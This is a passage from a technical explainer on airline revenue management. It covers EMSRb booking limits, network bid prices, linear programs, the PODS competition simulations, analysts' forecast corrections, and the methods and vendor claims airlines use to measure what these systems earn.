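where μ is the mean demand for the pooled classes, σ is the standard deviation of that demand, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose a 100-seat flight sells at $400, $250 and $160. Demand for the two higher fares averages 30 and 40, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. Only the $400 fare is higher than the $250 fare, so no pooling is needed. The ratio of the two fares is 250/400, or 0.625. With that ratio, the formula gives 26.8, so the airline protects about 27 seats for the $400 fare.

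To protect seats from the $160 fare, the airline pools demand for the other two fares. The pooled demand has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15.6, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The average fare is $314, because 30 passengers at $400 and 40 at $250 would pay $22,000 in total. The formula now gives 69.6, or about 70 protected seats. The airline would therefore sell at most 30 tickets at $160, and at most 73 at $160 and $250 combined.

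EMSRb is a heuristic that usually comes close to the best answer. It treats all 70 customers as if they paid $314, though each pays either $400 or $250, and the airline will decide later how many of the 70 seats to keep for the $400 customers. Exact methods, published in the early 1990s, take that later decision into account. They protect about 71 seats on this flight, so EMSRb is off by about one seat.

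Other simplifications probably matter more. EMSRb keeps both assumptions behind Littlewood's rule, the strict order of booking and the independence of demand. Belobaba's 2008 MIT lecture, *Airline Revenue Management*, lists a third, that the airline sets its limits only once. Hortaçsu and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't account for any substitution. If a customer can't get the $160 fare on the 9 a.m. flight and buys a ticket on the same airline's 11 a.m. flight, the calculation for the 9 a.m. flight counts that customer as lost.

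The calculation assumes that booking limits are set only once, and airlines partly make up for this by rerunning it as bookings arrive. In Belobaba's example, a 135-seat cabin opens with a limit of 40 seats on its cheapest class, priced at $140, and the airline expects 27 bookings in the $220 class. By a later checkpoint, it has sold 17 seats in the $220 class and expects to sell another 20, so the new calculation closes the $140 class after 32 sales. Belobaba attributes a substantial part of the revenue gain to such revisions, but says people still need to step in when bookings surge for a reason the calculation doesn't account for, such as a special event.

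### Where single-leg limits fail

The main problem, which American had already encountered, is that closing a fare class from Los Angeles to Dallas also turns away passengers connecting to Miami, even when the Miami flight has plenty of room.

A related problem is that EMSRb needs one fare for each class on each leg. Poelt (2016), in *History of revenue management*, says airlines used either the local fare or an average over every itinerary using the leg. On a flight into a hub, that average might combine the fare for a short local trip with fares several times as high for long-haul connections.

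Poelt, a revenue management specialist at Lufthansa, points out that single-leg limits work as well as any other method when both flights have empty seats, because the airline should then accept everyone. When both flights are busy, the airline should usually prefer two local passengers to one connecting passenger, because a connecting ticket tends to cost less than two separate ones, but class limits give it no way to do so.

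Single-leg records also make demand harder to estimate. If the discount class was open on the flight to Dallas but closed on the connecting flight to Miami, travelers to Miami could not buy a discount fare, and their demand is missing from the data. The Dallas records still show the class as open, as if anyone who wanted a discount could have bought one.

### Bid prices

A bid price is the estimated revenue an airline loses by selling one more seat on a leg now. The airline accepts a booking request only if the fare covers the total of the bid prices for all the legs in the trip. *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 1998) credits the idea to Robert Simpson's work at MIT in 1989 and Elizabeth Williamson's 1992 doctoral thesis.

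Suppose an airline offers a $240 discount ticket from Los Angeles to Dallas and a $330 discount ticket from Los Angeles to Miami via Dallas. The bid price is $250 for the first flight and $60 for the second. The airline refuses the Dallas passenger, whose fare is below $250, but accepts the Miami passenger, whose fare is above the two bid prices' total of $310. If a convention in Miami raises the second bid price to $150, the total becomes $400 and the airline refuses the Miami passenger too.

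The airline stores only one bid price per leg, which greatly reduces the data it has to keep for a large network. McGill and van Ryzin cite a system for United, Lufthansa and SAS that covered 4,000 flights and 350,000 passenger itineraries a day.

Bid prices, however, required better communications between travel agents and airlines. The systems that agents used could store only whether each fare class was open on each leg. Poelt explains that airlines had to set up direct links to send agents' requests to their own inventory systems. The airline's system then compared the fare with the bid prices and replied within seconds. A separate program recalculates the bid prices on fixed days before departure, or when the schedule changes or a user intervenes.

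Airlines also had to stop travelers going only to Dallas from booking the discount to Miami and then canceling the second flight, which left them with a Dallas seat in a class that was closed to local passengers. Reservation systems now treat the two flights as a unit and check availability again before allowing a partial cancellation.

### The linear program

Many airlines get their bid prices, or the displacement costs they use in virtual nesting, from a linear program. For every combination of itinerary and fare, j, let r be the fare, y the number of seats the program plans to sell, and E[D] the average forecast demand. The program chooses the values of y that

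maximize Σ rⱼyⱼ

subject to

- Σ yⱼ ≤ seats left, for each leg, counting every itinerary that uses it
- 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ E[Dⱼ], for each itinerary and fare

The airline uses the solution's capacity prices as bid prices, rather than using the planned sales directly. Each leg's capacity price is the extra revenue from having one more seat on that leg.

The table applies this to two 100-seat flights, with invented fares and forecasts. The convention changes only one forecast, raising expected demand for the $150 Dallas-to-Miami ticket from 20 to 80.

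| Ticket | Fare | Average demand | Planned sales, ordinary day | Planned sales, convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–Dallas | $400 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Los Angeles–Dallas | $250 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Los Angeles–Dallas | $240 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Los Angeles–Miami | $330 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Dallas–Miami | $300 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dallas–Miami | $150 | 20, or 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Dallas–Miami | $60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

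On the ordinary day, an extra seat would sell for $250 on the flight to Dallas and $60 on the flight to Miami, so those are the bid prices. During the convention, an extra Miami seat would bring in $150.

An analyst in charge of the Los Angeles–Dallas flight would see its 40 Miami passengers disappear, although no forecast for that flight had changed. If only 60 people wanted the $250 ticket, losing the Miami passengers would leave spare seats, and the flight's bid price would drop to $240. The convention in Miami would then lead the airline to sell the local discount in Los Angeles.

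One weakness of the method is that a bid price sets a minimum fare without limiting the number of sales. The plan for the ordinary day includes 30 tickets at $250, but if the airline never recalculated its bid price of $250, it would accept all 80 customers. Belobaba therefore stresses revising bid prices often.

The program also uses only average demand, which Talluri and van Ryzin call clearly unrealistic in *A Randomized Linear Programming Method for Computing Network Bid Prices*. If average demand on a leg is below capacity, the program sets the leg's bid price to zero. For example, a 100-seat flight might have a single fare of $200 and average demand of 95, with a standard deviation of 20. The program would assign no value to the last seat, but demand would reach 100 about 40 percent of the time, so the seat would be worth about $80.

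To fix this, Talluri and van Ryzin draw many random sets of demand, solve the program for each, and average the capacity prices. For one leg and one fare, this gives the same value as Littlewood's rule. American had looked at the idea in 1988 and decided that it took too much computing time for the improvement it brought.

The simple program still did well in Williamson's simulations, as long as it ran often. It produced more revenue than several methods that accounted for uncertainty in demand. Some of those methods set aside a separate block of seats for every itinerary, which distorts the value of a seat when many small groups of passengers could share it.

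### Why airlines don't calculate the exact answer

Dynamic programming could in principle find the best decision for every request. It starts at departure, when an unsold seat is worth nothing, and works backward through short periods with at most one request in each. For every possible number of remaining seats, it calculates J, the revenue the airline can expect from then on if it makes the best decisions. The airline should accept a request when

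fare ≥ J(seats left now) − J(seats left after the sale)

with both values taken at the start of the next period. The right side is the true cost of giving up the seats.

This is manageable for one flight. A 100-seat aircraft can have anything from 0 to 100 seats left, so the program needs 101 values of J for each period. Two such flights need 10,201 and three need more than a million, because every combination of remaining seats needs its own value. Talluri and van Ryzin give 5,000 legs and 300 seats as typical figures for a major airline. The number of combinations would then have more than 12,000 digits.

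Some airline systems compromise by solving the network approximately and then running a dynamic program on each leg. According to Fiig and colleagues, this produces a list of bid prices for each leg instead of one. The bid price can then rise as seats sell, even before the next network calculation.

Even perfectly calculated bid prices would not always lead to the best decisions, as Talluri and van Ryzin show with a small example. Two connecting flights have one seat left each, and there is time for two more requests. The next request will come from a connecting passenger paying $500 (a 40 percent chance) or from a local passenger paying $250 for either flight (30 percent for each). After that, there is an 80 percent chance that a connecting passenger will offer $500.

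If the airline sells to a local passenger, it gets $250 and can no longer serve the final customer. If it waits, it earns 80 percent of $500, or $400, on average. It should therefore refuse local passengers but accept a connecting one, a policy that earns $440 on average. But to refuse both kinds of local passenger, it has to set each bid price above $250. The two bid prices then add up to more than $500, so it has to refuse the connecting passenger as well. The most it can earn on average with bid prices is $400.

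Either seat is nearly useless without the other. Losing one costs the airline $400 and losing both also costs $400, so adding the two costs counts the same loss twice. This double counting matters less on a large scale. Talluri and van Ryzin proved that, with the right bid prices, the share of revenue lost shrinks toward zero as the number of seats and customers grows. *On Bid-price Controls for Network Revenue Management* later proved that a slightly modified bid-price control can come as close as desired to the best result. Both proofs assume that demand follows the airline's model, so neither result is guaranteed if the forecast is bad.

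A bid price can also lead to good decisions even when it is a poor estimate of what a seat is worth. Suppose the customers who pay most always book first. The airline should then sell to everyone in order of arrival, and a bid price of zero does that. But if an unexpected group asks for 40 seats, someone who relies on the zero will quote a price that is far too low. Talluri and van Ryzin warn about group requests in particular, because forecasts usually leave them out.

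### Displacement-adjusted virtual nesting

An airline can also use the linear program's prices without switching to bid-price control. Displacement-adjusted virtual nesting, which extends American's virtual nesting, uses them as opportunity costs (or displacement costs) when sorting passengers into buckets. EMSRb then sets a limit for each bucket.

The linear program provides the network information, and EMSRb adds the demand uncertainty that the linear program leaves out. The booking limits also stop sales after a set number, which a single bid price does not.

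Analysts still see limits on each flight under this method, but the limits no longer correspond to fares a customer could name. In Belobaba's example of a flight from Nice to Frankfurt, the cheapest ticket to Hong Kong ($499) starts in the same bucket as the full local fare ($450). If the Frankfurt–Hong Kong flight is busy, the adjustment moves the Hong Kong ticket to a lower bucket. When a bucket closes, an analyst has to find out which tickets are in it that day before judging whether the closure makes sense.

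### Customers who buy the cheapest open fare

All these methods assume that demand for each fare is independent of demand for the others. This was tolerable while ticket conditions, such as a required Saturday-night stay, kept most business travelers out of the cheap classes. As low-cost carriers expanded and other airlines simplified their fares to compete, more customers could buy the cheapest ticket available.

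When an airline opens a cheaper class, it gains new passengers but loses money on those who would have paid more. Fiig and colleagues adjust the fares to allow for this loss. The adjusted fare, or marginal revenue, is the net gain in revenue divided by the number of new passengers.

In their example, a flight has six fares with no conditions. At $1,200 it attracts about 31 passengers. Opening the $1,000 fare attracts another 11, who bring in about $10,900, but the airline loses about $6,200 because the first 31 now pay $200 less each. The net gain is $428 per new passenger, so the calculation should treat the $1,000 ticket as a $428 ticket. The table gives the results for all six fares, with EMSRb limits for a 100-seat aircraft.

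| Lowest open fare | Passengers who would buy | Revenue without a seat limit | Adjusted fare | Limit if conditions separate customers | Limit using adjusted fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 42.1 | $42,167 | $428 | 80 | 65 |
| $800 | 56.9 | $45,536 | $228 | 65 | 48 |
| $600 | 76.8 | $46,100 | $28 | 46 | 16 |
| $400 | 103.7 | $41,486 | −$172 | 20 | 0 |
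| $200 | 140.0 | $28,000 | −$372 | 0 | 0 |

The adjusted fares at $400 and $200 are negative, so the airline should keep both classes closed even if the plane leaves with empty seats. Fiig and colleagues proved that an airline can put the adjusted fares and demand into its existing optimizer as if customers' choices were independent. In a network, the airline also subtracts the displacement cost.

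The adjustment needs a separate model to estimate how many customers would pay more if the cheaper class closed. With average demand, a lowest fare of $600 leaves about 23 seats empty while the airline turns away customers willing to pay $400. An analyst might reasonably think this is a mistake, and it would be if the estimate were wrong. The adjustment also may not be the best remedy. *Application of an alternative expected marginal seat revenue method (EMSRc)* (Tavana and Weatherford, 2017) reports simulations in which another method did far better than EMSRb, with or without adjusted fares, when tickets carried no conditions.

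### Adoption, and what analysts could still check

*Dynamic pricing*, by Fiig, Goyons and colleagues, dates single-leg systems to the 1980s and network systems to the 1990s. In the mid-1990s, Gallacher could name only SAS, American and United among the handful of airlines using the newer network controls. Cathay Pacific and Lufthansa were close to having them or had them in part, and British Airways said its own system did the job "to some extent". American and US Airways moved to bid prices in 1998.

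Lufthansa made the change in stages. According to Poelt, it introduced network control of bookings in 1995, network forecasting in 1998, and network optimization in 2003. An airline can start with network control alone if its single-leg calculation produces bid prices, and Poelt estimates that this step yields about half of the full revenue gain.

Many airlines kept single-leg control. In a 2006 lecture, *Network Revenue Management*, Belobaba said that the "vast majority" of the world's airlines still controlled seats by fare class. The large US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied had used EMSRb for more than 25 years. In Poelt's view, single-leg control is enough for an airline with few connecting passengers, and a network system costs a lot to build and run. It needs new links to travel agents' systems and has to reconstruct passengers' whole trips from booking records.

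The forecasts also became harder to check. Poelt reports that at a large European network airline, the busiest 20 percent of origin-destination pairs carried 90 percent of the passengers. Most of the others have no bookings on a typical departure. A forecast of 0.1 passengers may be right on average but wrong for every individual flight, so an analyst learns almost nothing by comparing it with one day's bookings. Airlines can combine these small markets into larger groups, but then the forecasts no longer describe particular trips.

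An analyst who doubts an EMSRb limit of 30 can compare the forecast of 70 higher-paying customers with the 100 seats on the aircraft. To check a bid price of $250, the analyst would need the forecasts and fares for every connection, along with the bid prices of the connecting flights, which depend on other flights. In practice, the analyst can check the inputs, or change one and see how the bid price responds.

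An override on one flight can also affect another in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose an analyst expects late business travelers to Dallas and raises that flight's bid price from $250 to $280. The bid prices for the Dallas and Miami flights now add up to $340, so the airline also turns away connecting passengers to Miami who would pay $330. The Miami flight, which a different analyst may manage, loses up to 40 passengers.

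Network control changed how airlines divided the work. Under single-leg control, Poelt notes, an airline could split its network by geography and give each manager a part. Under network control, demand analysts handled forecasts and availability for whole trips, while route controllers handled overbooking and bid prices on individual legs. The two groups had to coordinate because both affected the revenue of the same flight.

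After Lufthansa switched to bid-price control in 1995, its sales staff also had trouble with the new system. They sent baskets of telex messages complaining that they couldn't get enough seats, even though the project team had already toured the company to explain the new logic. According to Poelt, most of the senders did not understand why their market now had fewer seats on a flight than another market. But some of the messages revealed real bugs, and a salesperson who saw only that a fare was unavailable couldn't tell a bug from a correct refusal.

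## Simulated airlines competing with different systems

Lufthansa's sales staff could see which requests the new system refused, but not whether the airline as a whole was earning more. Revenue after a change of system also depends on the economy and on competitors, and an airline can't run the same season under both systems. Airlines also keep their systems and results secret. For that reason, Wilson (1995), in *The Value of Revenue Management Innovation in a Competitive Airline Industry*, used a simulator to estimate what booking limits are worth to airlines that compete for the same passengers.

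The simulator is called PODS (Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator). Boeing built it in the early 1990s and began developing it jointly with MIT in 1994, according to Belobaba's *ePODS Airline Management Educational Game* (2006). PODS grew out of a Boeing model that predicted which flights passengers would choose from a schedule but ignored prices.

### How a run works

A run starts with a flight schedule, a list of fares and the average number of people who want to travel. For each departure day, the program draws the actual number at random around that average. In Wilson's runs, two-thirds of the people who wanted to travel were leisure travelers and the rest were on business.

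Each simulated passenger has a maximum price, a range of acceptable travel times and a dollar value for the nuisance of each ticket condition. Wilson's most expensive ticket cost $100 and had no conditions. The cheapest cost $40, but passengers had to buy it 14 days ahead, make a round trip, stay a Saturday night and give up any refund. The last three conditions added a nuisance value of $50 for the average business traveler and $20 for the average leisure traveler, so the ticket effectively cost them $90 and $60 respectively. A business traveler who could book 14 days ahead would often still choose it.

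Passengers choose the flight with the lowest total cost among those that suit them. If those flights have nothing they can afford, they try other departure times, and they stay home only if that fails too.

The airlines know none of these preferences. Each uses only its own past bookings to estimate the demand that went unrecorded because fare classes were closed, forecast future demand and set its booking limits. In Wilson's simulation, the airlines updated their limits in each of eight booking periods. After a flight leaves, the program adds its bookings to the airline's history and starts on the next departure. It repeats this many times and discards the early departures so that the starting forecasts don't influence the results.

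In PODS, someone who can't get the $40 ticket may pay $50 or fly with the competitor, and either choice changes what both airlines record and forecast next. A simpler test that fed an optimizer a fixed set of requests would leave out these effects, because the same people would ask for the same tickets whatever the airline did.

*Investigation of Competitive Impacts of Origin-Destination Control Using PODS* (Lee, 1998) includes two sets of simulations. In the first, passengers accepted only their first choice, and the airlines effectively had perfect booking records. In the second, more realistic set, passengers could switch, and demand for different trips rose and fell together. Displacement-adjusted virtual nesting performed better in the second set, while a network bid-price method performed worse. An airline that tested the two methods on fixed demand would have underestimated the difference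 between them.

### Booking limits against no limits

Wilson's simplest experiment had two airlines, each with one flight at the same time of day. Initially, both sold every seat to whoever asked first. Then one or both adopted EMSRb. The table gives the change in each airline's revenue.

| Average demand | Who adopts EMSRb | First airline | Second airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of seats | First only | +10.4% | −1.4% |
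| 90% of seats | Both | +10.3% | +11.0% |
| 120% of seats | First only | +68.7% | −3.1% |
| 120% of seats | Both | +46.5% | +47.0% |

When only one airline sets booking limits, the other takes the early discount customers that the first turns away. By the time most business travelers book, the flight without limits is nearly full, so the airline with limits gets most of them. But most of its extra revenue comes from leisure travelers who find the cheapest fare closed and buy a more expensive one.

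At the lower level of demand, the second airline's loss equals about 13 percent of the first airline's gain. At the higher level it is less than 5 percent, but this understates how much the first airline benefits from its competitor having no booking limits. When the competitor adopts them, the first airline's gain drops by about a third, from 68.7 to 46.5 percent.

Earlier simulations of isolated flights had put the gain from booking limits at 5 to 6 percent, and Wilson attributes the higher figure to competition. But in Wilson's own runs at moderate demand, EMSRa, the predecessor of EMSRb, raised revenue by 7.8 percent without a competitor and by 8.2 percent against an uncontrolled one. Most of the difference from the older estimates must therefore come from something else in the model. Competition mattered much more at 120 percent demand, where EMSRa raised revenue by 37 percent alone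 and by 68.7 percent against an uncontrolled competitor.

The gains also depended on the flight schedule. Wilson gave one airline a morning and an afternoon flight and its competitor a single flight. When the competitor flew at midday, the larger airline earned 9.3 percent more per flight by adopting EMSRa while the competitor did not. When the competitor flew at the same time as the afternoon flight, the larger airline gained 26.8 percent. It then had the only morning flight, for which demand averaged 135 percent of the seats, and many of the leisure travelers it refused flew with the competitor. If the smaller airline then adopted the same software, it earned only 2.2 percent more than it had at the start, while the larger one kept its gain.

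### How much of a network upgrade rivals pay for

By the late 1990s, airlines were more likely to be replacing EMSRb than adopting it. Lee started with two similar airlines that both used EMSRb on 100-seat aircraft, then gave one displacement-adjusted virtual nesting, which was the best network method overall. The airlines shared a hub in one of the three networks. In the other two, each had its own hub, and they competed only for connecting passengers.

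| Network | Average demand | Airline that upgrades | Rival on EMSRb | Rival's loss as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hub, 4 other cities | 80% | +1.14% | −0.55% | 48% |
| | 100% | +1.92% | −1.07% | 56% |
| | 120% | +2.68% | −0.45% | 17% |
| Separate hubs, 4 other cities | 80% | +0.48% | −0.55% | 115% |
| | 100% | +1.46% | −2.03% | 139% |
| | 120% | +2.44% | −1.67% | 68% |
| Separate hubs, 6 other cities | 80% | +1.14% | −0.66% | 58% |
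| | 100% | +2.09% | −1.92% | 92% |
| | 120% | +2.60% | −1.63% | 63% |

In most of these cases, the rival's loss is more than half the upgrading airline's gain. In two of them, the loss is larger than the gain, so the airlines together earned less after the upgrade. Lee concludes that part of the gain comes from winning the rival's high-paying passengers. An airline deciding whether to buy a network system should count that revenue, but it may not last once the rival buys one too. Because some of the gain is taken from the rival, adding up each airline's gain would overstate what the software earns for the industry.

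Some upgrades reduced an airline's revenue. Switching to the network bid-price method lowered it at every level of demand in both four-city networks, by up to 0.94 percent. With so few itineraries, the gaps between possible bid prices were too wide to control cheap bookings well, and the method also worked badly with the simple forecasts in these runs. Greedy virtual nesting ranked passengers by their total fare without subtracting displacement costs. At the shared hub, with demand at 120 percent, it accepted so many connecting passengers that valuable local ones went to the rival. The airline using it lost 0.84 percent of its revenue, and the rival gained 0.65 percent.

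Load factor would have been a poor guide to revenue gains in these simulations. With separate hubs and average demand equal to capacity, greedy virtual nesting raised the load on one quiet leg from 60 passengers to 70. Nearly all the extra passengers had the cheapest tickets, and the airline's revenue rose by only 0.26 percent.

Researchers have since asked the same question about newer methods. *Airline revenue management with segmented continuous pricing* gives one simulated airline a system that is not limited to a short list of fares, then tests ways that competitors with traditional systems could counter it.

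### Fares with fewer conditions

Wilson also tested what happens when passengers no longer have to buy cheaper tickets in advance. These runs had no competitor, and demand averaged 120 percent of capacity. Multiplying the passenger counts by the fares gives the revenue in the last two rows.

| Advance purchase | Control | Passengers | In cheapest class | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | None | 91 | 80 | $4,159 |
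| Required | EMSRa | 89 | 27 | $5,708 |
| Not required | None | 92 | 88 | about $3,880 |
| Not required | EMSRa | 92 | 85 | about $3,970 |

With the deadlines in place, EMSRa raised revenue by 37 percent. Without them it raised revenue by only about 2 percent, even though the planes were the fullest in the table and the discount tickets still required a Saturday-night stay. Business travelers could buy the $40 ticket until the last minute if it was still on sale. The airline's records then presumably contained few sales at higher fares, so the optimizer would have held back few seats for them.

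Later systems were designed to correct for this. In *Intelligent Aggressiveness*, Weatherford (2017) compared four remedies in PODS with two or four competing airlines. One multiplied the demand forecasts. The others changed the unconstraining method, adjusted the fares fed to the optimizer, or used hybrid forecasting, which forecasts customers who want a particular kind of ticket separately from those who will buy whatever is cheapest. On a large global network, the best single remedy gained between 0.4 and 4.3 percent with more restricted fares, and between 0.8 and 6.3 percent with fewer restrictions.

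In the restricted case, hybrid forecasting was almost always the best of the four remedies. It models customers better than simply multiplying the forecasts, which is the remedy closest to what an analyst does by raising every forecast for a route by 10 percent.

### What PODS assumes, and who pays for it

All these results depend on how the simulated passengers behave. Wilson based the cost of ticket conditions on a 1988 Boeing survey that asked travelers what they would be willing to do, then adjusted the figures until the mix of tickets sold looked plausible. Lee found that when fewer passengers were willing to pay more after a cheap class closed, total revenue fell, but the network methods' advantage over EMSRb grew.

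Wilson's version also left out cancellations, no-shows, overbooking and seasons. Average demand stayed the same throughout a run, which made forecasting from past bookings easier than it is for a real airline. Constant average demand also ruled out the trade fairs and sudden fare wars that analysts would correct for.

Airlines paid for much of the work. Continental and KLM sponsored Lee's research. By 2004 a consortium that included Lufthansa, Delta and Northwest was funding a large part of MIT's research in the field, according to slides from MIT ICAT, the university's air transportation center. The members used the findings to develop their own systems, so they had good reason to want realistic results, but less reason to fund research into whether the industry as a whole gains from each upgrade or what passengers lose.

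### Adding analysts to the simulation

The simulated airlines in PODS usually run without analysts, so nobody notices when a rival sells out. The system responds to a change in the rival's limits only after the change has affected bookings on many departures. An analyst who checks competitors' fares every morning seems likely to catch such changes sooner.

D'Huart (2010), in *A competitive approach to airline revenue management*, used PODS to study how an airline should respond to competitors' booking limits. If a competitor holds more seats for high-fare customers, fewer of those customers spill over to other airlines, so the best short-term response is to hold fewer seats for them. However, D'Huart found that competition rarely justified overriding the limits EMSRb produced. Adjusting the demand forecast according to which seats competitors currently had on sale could increase revenue substantially.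 That favors changing the forecast over overriding the limits, but the adjustment was a formula that a computer could apply to every flight.

Simulations outside PODS have represented the analysts more directly, though without rival airlines. In a 2019 paper, Rennie and colleagues simulated a single departure with 200 seats, on which customers bought the cheapest class available. Demand sometimes differed sharply from the forecast. The table shows the average change in revenue from replacing the wrong forecast with the right one, under plain EMSRb and under a version that adjusts fares for customers who would otherwise have paid more.

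| Actual demand compared with forecast | Correction under EMSRb | Correction with adjusted fares |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | +7.5% | +6.9% |
| 12.5% lower | +3.6% | +4.4% |
| 12.5% higher | −2.5% | +3.3% |
| 25% higher | −4.2% | +7.4% |

Under plain EMSRb, an analyst who raised a forecast that was too low would have lost the airline money. The method already reserved too many seats for expensive classes in this market, and the low forecast partly offset this. An airline that judged its analysts by forecast accuracy would have counted the change as an improvement even though it reduced revenue.

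With adjusted fares, correcting a large error was worth more than correcting a small one, because a very small error affects only seats worth about the same whether the airline protects them or sells them at a lower fare. In the earlier two-fare example, protecting one seat too many cost the airline $7, while the sixth extra seat added $75 to the loss. An analyst is therefore likely to gain little by adjusting a forecast that is already nearly correct.

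The gains in the table are upper estimates of what analysts could add with the better optimizer, because the simulation gave it perfect forecasts. Another test simulated analysts who received automated alerts during the booking period, corrected every real anomaly exactly and ignored every false alarm. The gain was highest when they acted fairly early, because before then there were too few bookings to reveal a problem, and later there were too few unsold seats for a correction to help as much.

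*Outlier detection in network revenue management* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2021) simulated a harder task for analysts, on a railway line with five stations, A to E, where the operator recorded bookings for each leg but not for each trip. If the trains from A to B and B to C both look unusually busy, the extra passengers might be going from A to C or all the way to E.

The researchers compared three analysts' responses, all made before bookings opened. A cautious analyst changed only the forecasts for single-leg trips on the two busy legs. A bolder one changed the forecast for every trip that used either leg. A third analyst changed the same single-leg forecasts and the forecast for the full journey from A to E, usually the most popular trip.

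When the unusual demand was for the full journey, the third approach earned on average 87 percent of the additional revenue that perfect knowledge would have brought. When the unusual demand was only for A to B, the bold approach earned less than leaving the forecasts alone, because it also introduced wrong forecasts for the legs from B to E. In that case, the cautious approach was the best possible.

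Analysts also have to choose which departures to examine. Experts at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, estimated that their analysts could reasonably adjust fewer than 1 percent of forecasts. In the simulations, when demand was unusual across the whole line, a ranked list of alerts nearly always had a genuine anomaly at the top. Changes in demand of about 10 percent, however, were hard to tell from ordinary variation.

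## How airlines measure what revenue management earns

Outside a simulator, the simplest way to judge a new revenue management system is to compare revenue before and after the switch, although demand, fares, capacity and competitors also change over that period.

South African Airways shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The airline switched from single-leg limits to network control in 2014. *Performance Measurement of South African Airways Origin-Destination Revenue Management* (Githiri, 2016) reports that it lost 1.6 billion rand in the 2013/14 financial year, 5.6 billion the next year and 1.5 billion the year after that. The new system appears to have greatly increased losses if the second year is compared with the first, but greatly reduced them if the third is compared with the second. Other causes probably explain most of both changes. For instance, an Ebola outbreak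 hit the airline's West African routes in 2014/15, and the airline's losses also depended on costs that booking limits don't affect, such as fuel.

Airlines often use revenue per available seat instead, which leaves out costs and allows for changes in capacity. But it still rises and falls with the market.

### The revenue opportunity measure

American's operations research subsidiary, American Airlines Decision Technologies, devised a measure that depends less on the market. Mak (1992), in *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management*, explains how it works. After a flight has left, the airline estimates how many people wanted each fare, then makes two calculations. In the first, it sells to those customers in the order they would have booked, with no limit except the size of the aircraft. In the second, it has perfect hindsight and fills the seats from the highest fare down. The difference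 between the two results is the revenue opportunity, and the airline's score is the share of it that the flight actually earned:

score = (actual revenue − revenue with no controls) ÷ (revenue with perfect hindsight − revenue with no controls)

Suppose a 100-seat flight has fares of $150 and $400. Eighty people ask for the cheaper ticket, and then 40 ask for the expensive one. The airline sells 66 tickets at $150 and 34 at $400.

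| How the airline sells the seats | $150 tickets | $400 tickets | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Actual sales | 66 | 34 | $23,500 |
| Perfect hindsight, if 40 people wanted the full fare | 60 | 40 | $25,000 |
| Perfect hindsight, if 48 people wanted the full fare | 52 | 48 | $27,000 |

The airline earned $3,500 of a possible $5,000, so its score is 70 percent. Its records show only the 34 full-fare sales, so it has to estimate how many more people wanted that fare after the flight filled up. If it estimates 14 instead of 6, the hindsight figure rises to $27,000 and the score falls to 50 percent, although the flight earned the same revenue. If it assumes that it turned away no full-fare customers, the score is 100 percent.

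The no-control figure is also an estimate, and it depends on the order in which people book. If some full-fare customers book early, 26 of them might get seats without controls instead of 20, which would make the no-control revenue $21,500 and the score 57 percent. Githiri describes a simulation built for Lufthansa to measure how much such errors distort the score. Researchers know the true demand in a simulation, so they can calculate the score from both the true and the estimated figures and compare them.

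Even an ideal system would not score 100 percent, because no forecast can predict exactly who will turn up. In the earlier example of Littlewood's rule, the airline earned about $21,500 a flight with the best possible limits and $16,000 with no controls. With perfect hindsight, it would earn about $23,100, so those limits would score a little over 75 percent on average.

The score also depends on how full the flights are. Mak simulated a flight with average demand of 200 passengers and used EMSRb to set the limits. The method captured 52 percent of the opportunity with 150 seats, 34 percent with 170, 16 percent with 190, and 6 percent with 210. An airline's score could therefore improve from one year to the next just because its planes were fuller.

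### American's $1.4 billion

Smith and colleagues, who worked for the same subsidiary, reported that American estimated the benefit of yield management at $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year from then on. Robert Crandall gave the same estimate in a statement quoted on MIT OpenCourseWare. The figure probably comes from the calculation Mak describes, in which American subtracted each flight's estimated revenue without controls from its actual revenue and added up the differences. The total may also include gains from overbooking.

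In the example, this difference is $3,500. It does not depend on the hindsight figure, but it depends heavily on how many discount customers the airline thinks it turned away. The records show 66 discount sales, but the 14 customers turned away are an estimate. If the airline had turned away only 6, a flight without controls would have sold 72 discount tickets and 28 expensive ones, for $22,000, and the benefit would be only $1,500.

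It is also unclear which years the $1.4 billion covers. Mak cites a 1990 version of the paper and dates the benefit to 1986 through 1990. The benefit averages about $470 million a year over three years, or $280 million over five. American's forecast of $500 million a year fits the shorter period better. If American ran 2,000 flights a day, $470 million a year would be about $640 a flight.

The estimate's biggest limitation is that it compares American's revenue with what the airline would have earned without booking limits. Hundreds of analysts were already setting limits by hand before DINAMO, so the $1.4 billion is an estimate of what the limits were worth, whether analysts or software set them. If the analysts' limits were any better than none, the software itself added less than that.

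### Claims of percentage gains

According to INFORMS, Thomas Cook, who ran the subsidiary, wrote in 1989 that an effective system could raise revenue by 5 to 7 percent. His unit later sold its technology to outside clients, so it stood to gain if they believed the figure. In 2005, Donovan reported that Sabre Airline Solutions claimed the same gain for its AirMax software. Cook's unit had taken the Sabre name in the 1990s, so the second claim does little to confirm the first.

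Other estimates are similar. Githiri cites Belobaba's estimate of 4 to 6 percent; airlines helped to fund Belobaba's research. Berto's *Rail Yield Management* (2019) cites a range of 3 to 7 percent from two earlier writers, compared with selling seats to whoever asks first. Donovan also reports that Delta credited yield management with $300 million a year, though Delta's managers had an interest in showing their investment had paid off.

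Some claims concern improvements to a system that an airline already has. Githiri cites Weatherford and Poelt, the Lufthansa specialist, for gains of 2 to 12 percent on particular US routes. Bhatia, Boutin and colleagues, writing for Boston Consulting Group, say their method raised clients' revenue per available seat mile by 1 to 2 percent, and by as much as 20 percent on some routes. The firm was selling that method, and it picked its best result from many routes, some of which will have a very good year by chance.

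An airline can't add these figures together or compare them directly, because a 5 percent gain over no controls and a 2 percent gain over an existing system have different starting points.

### Tests on real flights

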